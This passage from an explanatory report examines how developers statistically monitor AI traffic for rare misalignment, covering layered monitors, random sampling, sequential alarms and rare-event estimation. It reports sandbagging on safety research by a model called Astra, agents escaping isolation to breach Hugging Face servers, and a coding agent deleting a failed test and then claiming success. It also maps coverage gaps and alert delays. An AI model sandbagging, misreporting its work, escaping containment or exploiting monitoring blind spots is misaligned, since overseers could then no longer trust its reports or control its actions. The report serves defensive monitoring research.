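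A developer can give a stronger guarantee if it fixes the list of known types before sampling and assumes that its audit recognises every case outside the list. All new types together then count as one event. If the audit finds no such cases, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.43 per 100,000 on their combined incidence, however many types there are.

Williams and colleagues could not use this argument, because they assumed only that their audit would find types with at least ten cases. Many small types could escape such an audit. If there were 5,000 new types, each with an incidence of 0.2 per 100,000, they would make up 1% of all responses and appear about 7,000 times in the sample, but the chance that any of them reached ten cases would be about 1%. The Good–Turing estimate would not help, because it relies on types with a single case, which the audit would not have recorded.

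This situation cannot occur if there are at most ten new types. If each has an incidence below 2.86 per 100,000, their combined incidence is below 28.6 per 100,000.

| Assumptions, for 700,000 responses at 95% confidence | Upper limit on unseen or new types, per 100,000 |
|---|---:|
| Any number of types, none seen exactly once | 1,100 |
| At most ten new types, each found if it has ten cases | 28.6 |
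| Known types listed in advance, every new case recognised, none found | 0.43 |

Assuming ten types lowers the limit by a factor of nearly 40 compared with the first row, but the data cannot confirm that assumption.

### What better scores would change

Combining monitors is one way to improve scores, and better scores can relax the limits that come from failures resembling ordinary responses. If k monitors make independent errors and each gives a failure a shift of μ, adding their scores and dividing by √k gives a combined shift of √k × μ. Three monitors with shifts of 2.74 would together reach 4.75, enough to pick out individual cases. If the monitors' scores for ordinary responses had a correlation of 0.5, as those of similar language models might, the combined shift would be only 3.36.

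No score can detect a type that is absent from the sample, so the threshold of 0.76 per 100,000 for one case and ten types still applies. Combining monitors also cannot help detect a type that shifts none of their scores.

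## How should live monitoring divide its reviews and decide when to raise an alarm?

OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 traffic examined one stored sample. Continuous monitoring adds two problems. A developer can do only a limited number of careful reviews a day, so it has to choose which traffic gets them. It also has to decide repeatedly whether the evidence so far justifies interrupting someone's work or stopping a model.

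### OpenAI's layers of review

The internal monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 sends less and less traffic to more and more expensive reviewers. According to the technology news site Diario TI, it has four layers:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, the small classifiers that scan a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
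- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent work with the same context the agent had when it acted.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the other agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that call for intervention, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3, which OpenAI uses for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

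The alignment reviewers also compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns, according to NDTV Profit. This helps with new types of failure, because one strange report may look like an accident until several similar ones appear.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar designs, in which probes screen the traffic and a language model reviews what they flag. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that both look for misuse by people, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, rather than misalignment. Their designers could describe the harm in advance, which someone searching for a new kind of failure can't do.

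### The random 5%

If the probes don't react to a new type of misbehaviour, they pass no cases of it to later layers. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag.

Let q be the share of a type's cases that the probes flag. The share that reaches the reviewer is then

q + 0.05 × (1 − q).

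If the probes miss the type completely, q is 0 and only 5% of cases reach the reviewer. The probes must process about 700,000 ÷ 0.05 = 14 million items to give the reviewer 700,000 randomly chosen ones, as many as in the audit of GPT-5.4 traffic. The table shows how much traffic the system needs to give the reviewer 20 cases on average when a failure occurs at the threshold rate of 2.86 per 100,000.

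| Cases the probes flag | Cases that reach the reviewer | Items needed with the random 5% | Items needed without it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5% | 14 million | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 14.5% | 4.8 million | 7 million |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.33 million | 1.4 million |
| 90% | 90.5% | 773,000 | 778,000 |

Choosing a share of the reviews at random makes little difference for a failure that the probes usually catch. It helps almost entirely in the top rows, where new types of failure are most likely to be.

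Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items can also take up most of the reviewer's time. If the probes flagged 2% of all items, a random 5% of the rest would add another 4.9% of the total. About 71% of the reviewed items would then be unflagged ones, and nearly all of those would be harmless. A developer under pressure to save money might be tempted to cut the random sample.

The random share also helps estimate how well the probes detect known failures. Suppose the reviewer confirms 500 cases among the flagged items and 5 in the random share, which covers 1 in 20 of the rest. The probes then probably missed about 100 cases (5 × 20), so their sensitivity is about 500/600, or 83%. Because the estimate depends on only 5 cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 68% to 94%.

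Some traffic needs no random sampling because every item is reviewed. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs (the training of OpenAI's most capable models by trial and reward) and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the model reviewer.

Random sampling cannot help when the reviewer does not recognise the failure. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account of one such failure at OpenAI. Researchers noticed that the model added needless steps to safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

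OpenAI then built a test with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities work. No single session could have shown that difference. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that the model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly.

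### Random, risk-based and mixed sampling

OpenAI's design is to review everything the probes flag as risky, plus a small random sample of the rest. A developer could instead review a purely random sample of all traffic, or only the riskiest traffic.

To compare these choices, let g be the share of traffic in the risky group, h the share of a failure's cases that fall in that group, and f the share of reviews spent on it. Relative to random sampling, the expected number of cases found is

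f × h/g + (1 − f) × (1 − h)/(1 − g).

In the next table, the risky group is 10% of the traffic, and the developer has 700,000 reviews to look for a failure at the threshold. Under the mixed plan, half the reviews go to the risky group and half to the rest.

| Share of the failure's cases in the risky group | Random | Mixed | Risky group only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 20 | 91 | 180 |
| 50% | 20 | 56 | 100 |
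| 10% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0% | 20 | 11 | 0 |

Reviewing only the risky group is best when the risk score is informative about the failure, but it finds nothing when the failure occurs entirely outside that group. The mixed plan gives up half of the possible gain in the first row. In the last row, it would still find 11 cases on average, with about a two in three chance of finding at least ten. The mixed plan is therefore a good choice for a developer who doesn't know which row describes the next new failure.

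The best risk signals for finding new kinds of misbehaviour depend as little as possible on lists of known failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses people's responses to a model as the signal. Users often show that something has gone wrong even when the fault has no name, and a reasoning model can then read the conversation and diagnose it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain failures.

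A twofold concentration would raise the expected count from 20 to at most 40. That is much less than the six- to elevenfold gains Pinterest achieved for known violations, but the signal may work for a wider range of faults. It would work badly for failures that users enjoy or never notice. For example, a user may enjoy a conversation that reinforces their delusions, or may not notice that the model has invented a fact.

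OpenAI has also described LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose the conversations most worth evaluating. Any such method that learns from cases it has already found will tend to find similar ones, so a developer using it still needs to choose a share of its reviews at random, without input from the classifiers.

### Traffic that no monitor reads

However a developer divides its reviews, they can't catch misbehaviour in a workload that gets none. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active. During one evaluation, agents running an internal research model escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and they later ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. The monitors in use elsewhere could not have detected this sooner, however sensitive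 they were.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system. According to Diario TI, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent check of it. It also strengthened the monitors after learning what had happened, so the replay tested them on a known failure.

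A later case is better evidence because it happened live. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-use environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

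### What the published counts support

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from monitoring its internal coding agents. At that time, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session after it ended. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of agent runs over five months. It rated none at the highest level of severity and about 1,000 at a moderate level, many of which came from staff deliberately testing the system.

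"Tens of millions" suggests at least 20 million runs. On that assumption, the moderate alerts amount to at most 5 per 100,000 runs, and the natural rate was lower because of the deliberate tests. For the count of zero, the rule of three gives an upper limit of

3 / (20,000,000 × s),

where s is the monitor's sensitivity. If the monitor recognises every case of the highest severity, the true rate is at most about 1 in 6.7 million runs. If it recognises one case in ten, the limit is 1 in 667,000, and for a behaviour that it never recognises there is no limit.

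The limit also applies only to runs that the monitor read. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that less than 0.1% of agent activity was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly from custom or local set-ups. A failure present in all of those unmonitored runs could affect up to 100 in 100,000 runs overall without changing the published count. That is more than 6,000 times the limit for the monitored runs. A small gap in coverage can therefore matter more than the size of the sample when a developer claims that something is extremely rare.

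Coverage can also be lower than a developer believes. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026 and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. This finding shows why someone other than the developer should check coverage. It does not correct the figure in the March report, which covered an earlier five months. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems the two organisations found, but they did not assess the later changes.

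Outsiders can confirm common failures more easily than rare ones. AI News reports that the most common kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, such as circumventing restrictions and deception, each affected less than 1% of traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, drawn from a public collection and from the work of Transluce, the research organisation behind the study. It found severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

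Two per cent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions so, allowing for sampling error, the rate of each behaviour is between about 1.7% and 2.3%. The difference from OpenAI's figures may come from different agents, users or definitions of "severe". The sample is too small to check a claim about very rare failures, because a behaviour that never appeared in 8,600 sessions could still occur in 35 of every 100,000.

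Anthropic found four incidents in a far larger set of about 481 million transcripts. If the incidents were independent, the underlying rate would lie between about 1 in 440 million and 1 in 47 million. They may not have been independent, since a single fault in a test environment can cause more than one incident.

Some disclosures are useful even though they can't be used to estimate how common a behaviour is. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports show that the behaviours exist and let other researchers look for them. To estimate how often each behaviour occurs, researchers would also need to know how much traffic OpenAI had searched for it.

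### How long detection takes

A continuous monitor accumulates its sample day by day, so its detectable-incidence threshold falls as time passes. If a developer reviews R randomly chosen items a day, and the reviewer recognises a share s of the cases of a failure with incidence θ, the expected time until it has flagged m cases is

T = m / (R × θ × s) days.

At 100,000 reviews a day and with a perfect reviewer, a failure that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 reviews produces an average of 2.86 flags a day. The first flag arrives after about 8.4 hours on average, and the tenth after 3.5 days. It takes a week, or the same 700,000 reviews as before, to be nearly certain of getting ten.

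| Incidence per 100,000 | First case, on average | Tenth case, on average | Ten cases with 99.5% probability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 48 minutes | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 2.86 | 8.4 hours | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 2.7 years | 5.5 years |

If the reviewer recognises half of the cases, all the times in the table double. If the probes miss the failure, R includes only the reviews in the random share.

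OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures "may require prolonged observation to detect". The bottom rows show how long that could take, and a developer may not have that much time. If a model stays in service for 90 days, the monitor collects nine million reviews of it and reaches a threshold of about 0.22 per 100,000. The next model may have different faults, so the count has to start again.

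The number of people affected in the meantime follows a surprisingly simple rule. If the whole service produces V responses a day, the average number of cases that have occurred by the time the monitor flags the m-th one is

V × θ × T = m × V / (R × s).

The average number of cases that occur before the monitor finds one doesn't depend on how rare the failure is, because a rarer failure takes longer to find but its harm also builds up more slowly. With 2.5 billion responses a day and 100,000 reviews that miss nothing, the monitor reads one response in 25,000, so on average 25,000 cases will have occurred by the time it reads the first, and 250,000 by the tenth. The developer can reduce these numbers only by reviewing a larger share of the traffic, choosing better which responses to review, or using a reviewer that misses fewer cases.

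Even a much larger sample would not protect against a failure whose first case could do serious damage. That is a good reason for OpenAI to review all of its frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic. When V and R are equal and the reviewer is reliable, the first case that occurs is also the first one flagged, and the remaining delay depends on how soon the review happens. OpenAI is moving towards checking these workloads at least every 30 minutes.

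The formula also helps in choosing a reviewer, since doubling R has the same effect as doubling s. A cheap model that catches half as many cases as an expensive one, at a fifth of the cost, would find the first case 2.5 times sooner on the same budget. This holds only if there is enough traffic to use the extra reviews and the cheap model can recognise the type of misbehaviour at all.

OpenAI found that a monitor built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than monitors built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not give the detection rates, so readers cannot tell whether the stronger reviewer was worth its cost.

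### Looking at the same data again and again

Developers also monitor whether known failures have become more common. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The more often someone checks the figures, the more likely they are to see an alarming result by chance.

Suppose nothing has changed, and the developer raises an alarm whenever a test is significant at the 5% level. If each day's test uses only that day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is

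1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Tests on accumulating data are more correlated than tests on separate data, because each one includes all the data from the one before, so the risk of a false alarm rises more slowly. With equally spaced looks and an ordinary two-sided test, that risk is about 14% after 5 looks, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. If the looks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain. A developer who watches 20 unrelated categories would have a 99.7% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 looks.

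Sequential tests correct for this by setting a limit that holds over the whole period of monitoring. Abraham Wald developed the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. Suppose the developer would normally expect μ cases by now, has seen c, and wants to know whether the rate has risen by a factor of k. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two rates explain the count:

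likelihood ratio = k^c × e^(−(k − 1) × μ).

If the rate has not changed, this ratio averages 1 at every check. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative and behaves this way has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check as often as it likes and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

For example, suppose a failure normally produces 3 cases a day and the developer is testing for a doubling. Over three days, 9 cases are normal. With 17 cases the ratio is 2^17 × e^(−9) ≈ 16, and with 18 it is about 32, so the 18th case triggers the alarm. If the developer had planned a single test for that day and never looked before, 15 cases would have been enough. The alarm needs three more because the developer can check at any time.

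### How vaccine researchers do it

Researchers who monitor vaccines have used sequential tests for years. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink connects the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with several large health-care organisations, whose records show who received a vaccine and who later fell ill. Analysts repeatedly check these records for selected illnesses while a vaccine is in use.

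Wald's test requires them to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how much a new vaccine might raise a risk. They often use a variant called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which inserts the value that best fits the data, c/μ. When c is larger than μ, the logarithm of the ratio becomes

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

Choosing k after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely, so the limit has to be higher. It also depends on how long surveillance will last. If surveillance ends once 10 cases would normally have occurred, the limit for a 5% total risk of a false alarm is about 3.47, compared with ln 20 ≈ 3.00 for a fixed k. The table shows what this means in numbers of cases.

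| Cases normally expected so far | Cases that trigger a single planned test | Cases that trigger the sequential test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 |

A simpler correction is to require stronger evidence at each analysis. When researchers in the Datalink monitored the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines each week, they required a one-sided p-value below 0.0048 to declare a signal. This kept the total false-alarm risk below 5% over two years of weekly analyses.

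Sequential tests correct for checking the data repeatedly, but not for a wrong baseline. OpenAI notes that changing users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models in chatbot traffic. For example, a rush of requests for citations at the start of a school term may double the rate of invented citations without any change in the model.

The Covid-19 researchers reduced this problem by comparing recently vaccinated people with others who, on the same calendar day, were several weeks past their last dose. A developer could similarly give a new model to a random group of its users first and compare them with those who still have the old one.

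### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

Both kinds of test count illnesses on a list drawn up in advance, but the best-known alarm about a Covid-19 vaccine in the United States came from a handful of individual reports. On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine. They had received six reports of a blood clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. About 6.8 million people had received the single-dose vaccine by then.

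Six cases in 6.8 million is 0.09 per 100,000. The standard of ten cases and ten types sets a threshold of 0.29 per 100,000 for a sample of that size, more than three times as high. The agencies could act at a lower incidence because the combination of clots and low platelets was so unusual. Clots normally use up few platelets, so doctors do not expect to find the two together.

Suppose chance alone would have produced an average of 0.1 such cases among the recipients in that period. The probability of six or more would then be about 1 in 800 million. If the vaccine had instead caused six extra cases of a common illness, on top of 1,000 that would have occurred anyway, nobody could have noticed, because the total varies by about 32 through chance. Even a weak signal would have required more than 50 extra cases.

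American doctors already had a description to work from when the alarm was raised, because European regulators had linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine a week earlier. The pause drew attention to the problem, and more cases came to light. By the time the agencies lifted it on 23 April, they knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses, roughly double the original rate. The first six cases had been enough to show that the problem existed, but too few had been reported to show how common it was.

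A developer can likewise separate distinctive events from ordinary ones, raising an alarm at the first case of something that should never happen and using sequential tests for things that happen every day. Twenty cases of a new kind of invented fact would not stand out among the roughly 2,250 responses with fabricated facts in the GPT-5.4 sample, because that count varies by about 47 through chance. But an isolated agent normally never reaches the internet, so a single case is enough to notice. In September, OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning after one case.

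Whether an event is distinctive depends on what the monitor records. An outgoing connection from an isolated environment stands out in a network log but may look like routine work in a transcript, which is a good reason for Layer 3 to use both.

### When to wake someone

An alarm also has a cost, and at low incidence most alarms are false. A simple rule is to alert a person when

p > C / L,

where p is the probability that the alert is real, C is the cost of a false alarm and L is the loss that a prompt response would prevent. If a false alarm wastes one hour and a response to a real incident saves 1,000, it is worth alerting someone even when the chance that the incident is real is only 1 in 1,000.

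The rule fails if alerts become so frequent that people stop taking them seriously. A system that handles a million items a day and wrongly sends 1 in 100,000 of them to a person would interrupt someone ten times a day. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from running alerts around the clock for every workload. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can reach someone at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned alerts off for internal Codex traffic.

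These arrangements can add more delay than the monitors remove. If working hours run from nine to five on weekdays, an alert at a random time waits about 15 hours on average, and one that arrives just after five on a Friday waits 64 hours. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation, and in OpenAI's replay the alert came a little over 30 hours before the breach. If the alert had arrived on a Friday evening under the present rules, reviewers might not have seen it in time, unless the system had paused the work automatically, as it can for some critical alerts.

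OpenAI also runs a version of the system on customers' traffic when models that exceed its critical threshold for cybersecurity use tools. This version can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Although this protects privacy, a new failure could trigger alerts at several companies without anyone being able to notice the pattern, because each company sees only its own alerts.

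For its internal traffic, OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would cut a possible wait from 64 hours to 30 minutes, but every unanswered false alarm would also stop legitimate work.

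## What can be learned about failures too rare for the sample?

A failure that occurs once in every ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 30 million. The failure would still happen regularly in a popular service, since a billion conversations would contain about 100 cases.

### Why testing alone is not enough

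Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this target runs for ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

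Fixing each fault as it appears makes a program more reliable, but Butler and Finelli calculated that it doesn't shorten the test enough. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after engineers removed one fault and 0.08% after they removed six. At that rate of improvement, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

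Another approach is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. This works if the programs fail independently, but Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. A developer who relies on a monitor has a similar problem, because the monitor's miss rate comes from known failures and may be far higher for the rare ones that matter most. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and the monitor misses 1 in 100 known failures, multiplying the two rates gives one missed failure in every ten million conversations, but only if the monitor catches the rare failures as reliably as the known ones.

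In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice. They concluded that combining several kinds allows stronger claims, but not ones strong enough for the most critical systems.

A Bayesian calculation shows how little a clean record guarantees. With a uniform prior, if N conversations have passed without a failure, the chance that the next M will also pass without one is

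(N + 1) / (N + M + 1).

After one million conversations without a failure, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives about a 50% chance that the next million will also be free of failures, and a 9% chance that the next ten million will be. Jeffreys' prior gives 71% and 30%. Under the uniform prior, the developer could be 95% confident of seeing no failures only over a period with about a nineteenth as many conversations as the test.

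Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't show a low enough failure rate for systems such as avionics, but asks whether software needs to be that reliable. It may not if developers can repair faults before they do much harm. Suppose a developer fixes every fault the first time it appears. A fault with incidence θ goes unseen through N conversations with probability (1 − θ)^N, so its average contribution to the remaining failure rate is

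θ × (1 − θ)^N.

If a fault causes failures in a fraction θ of conversations, the chance that it never appears in N conversations is about e^(−θN). If every fault that appears is repaired, the fault therefore adds about θe^(−θN) to the remaining failure rate on average. This amount is largest when θ is about 1/N, where it equals about 0.37/N. After one million conversations, ten faults would therefore leave an average rate of at most 3.7 failures per million, however common they were at the start. Lowering that limit to 1 in ten million would take 37 million conversations. The calculation assumes that the monitor recognises every fault the first time it appears and that every repair works.

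Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target requires only about 1.3 years of testing. Chatbots are closer to this exception than flight software is. The flight program in their example receives ten inputs a second and must fail on no more than about 3 in a million billion of them, whereas a large AI developer could readily generate 30 million responses. But testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than producing it. A developer therefore gains most from methods that reduce how many responses need careful review.

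### Sampling where failures are likely

Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and 1% of traffic contains 90% of the cases. If a developer samples only from that 1%, the incidence rises 90-fold, to 9 in a million. An audit that requires ten cases and allows for ten new types needs about 20 expected cases, so it would have to review about 2.2 million conversations instead of 200 million. The developer would still need about 222 million ordinary conversations to get those 2.2 million.

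Statisticians call this stratified sampling when they divide the traffic into groups and choose a sampling rate for each. In importance sampling, the rate can vary from one item to the next. Both methods distort the measured incidence. The developer corrects this, as Pinterest does, by giving each sampled item a weight:

estimated incidence = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of items sampled, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if item xᵢ contains the failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of drawing that item is p(xᵢ) under ordinary random sampling and q(xᵢ) under the developer's method. If the method makes an item 50 times more likely to be drawn, a failure in that item counts as one fiftieth of a case.

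For example, a developer might split a million reviews evenly between the risky 1% and the other 99%. Each item from the risky part then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The reviews of the risky part would find 4.5 cases on average. After weighting, that gives an incidence of 0.9 in ten million, close to the true value of 1.

This estimate is correct on average no matter where the failures occur, but it can be badly wrong in almost every individual sample. The table shows what happens when the risky part contains fewer of the failures than the developer believed. Estimates are per ten million conversations, and the true value is always 1.

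| Share of failures in the risky 1% | Average estimate if no case appears elsewhere | Chance that a case appears elsewhere | Average estimate if one does |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5% | 21 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 20 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 4.4% | 20 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.9% | 20 |

In the third row, about 96% of samples contain no case from outside the risky part, and their estimates are on average ten times too low. In most of the remaining samples, a single outside case makes the estimate about 20 times too high. The developer could not tell from a typical sample that the guess about where failures occur was wrong.

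Sampling only the risky part of the traffic is even worse, because weighting cannot correct for missing failures that had no chance of being selected. If the developer instead draws half of the reviewed sample at random from all traffic, no weight can exceed 2.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could estimate how often very rare failures occur by oversampling conversations where misalignment is likely and correcting for the bias this introduces. To choose those conversations, a developer has to know something about the failure in advance.

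### Reweighting a model's inputs and outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a model would choose a particular token next. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple random sampling would almost always have found no cases.

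Two of the methods used importance sampling, which meant searching for inputs that made the target token more likely, then reweighting the results. These methods gave the most accurate estimates, but they work only if the search finds at least one input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton give the counterexample of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. A hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

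The researchers therefore also tried a method that needs no examples of the rare output. It splits the model's final internal state for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines parts from different inputs. The 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion combinations, and the method calculates what share of them would produce the target token. It assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling.

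All these methods require someone to specify the behaviour exactly, in this case as a single token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to whole responses, using a second model to judge whether each response was harmful. They first showed that testing one response per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

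To avoid generating so many responses, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activity that pushed it towards harmful answers. They sampled responses from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times more likely to write a response, that response counted as a thousandth of a case. A stronger push produces more harmful responses but makes them less like the original model's, so a few unusually large weights can dominate the estimate. The researchers reduced this problem by blending the two models' predictions or letting the unsafe version write only the beginning of each response.

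The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would have about a 95% chance of containing no failures.

The comparison provides little evidence about failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000. The researchers compared their estimates with results from 10,000 ordinary responses per request, and left out requests for which none of those responses was harmful. Wu and Hilton checked far smaller probabilities, but only for single tokens in tiny models.

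An accurate estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to live traffic. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 had a 9.3 in ten million chance of giving a harmful answer. For one rewording, the estimate was 19%, about 200,000 times higher. The incidence in live traffic is the average of these probabilities over all the prompts users write, so a developer would have to apply the method to a representative sample of real prompts. The researchers leave this to future work.

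The method requires the model's weights, which a developer has. It also requires examples of the behaviour, to build the unsafe version, and a judge that can recognise the behaviour, so it cannot estimate how often a failure that nobody has described occurs.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A prompt that has never caused a failure may still have had a real chance of causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each test query will produce a specified behaviour, then forecasts the highest probability to expect in a much larger set of queries.

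They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If p is the probability for a given query, they convert it to the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They then assume that, for the highest scores, the score exceeded by one query in n satisfies

ln(1/n) = a × ψ + b.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

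Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 1 in a million probability of causing a failure, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. According to the formula, it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The forecast for the most dangerous query in 100,000 is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, although none of the first 1,000 queries was likely to cause a failure.

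Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error for safety, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries.

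They also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Here the queries were different system prompts, the standing instructions that prepare a model for a particular job. On questions where no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average. The researchers caution that these answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

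The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the queries, which may be high even when no single query is especially likely to cause one.

The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The deployments in the study were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Researchers must again specify the behaviour in advance, since otherwise they have no probability to measure.

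### Searching for failures with agents

A developer can also search for prompts that cause failures, without first estimating how often the failures occur. Transluce did this in 2025 for behaviours described in ordinary language. According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that produced a specified behaviour in models such as Llama and Qwen. It also proposed a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses show the behaviour.

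A search can give only a lower bound on how often a failure occurs, because it may miss some of the prompts that cause it. If prompts of the kind it finds make up 1 in a million real prompts, and half of them cause the failure, then the failure occurs on at least 1 in 2 million real prompts. The rate could be much higher if other kinds of prompt also cause it.

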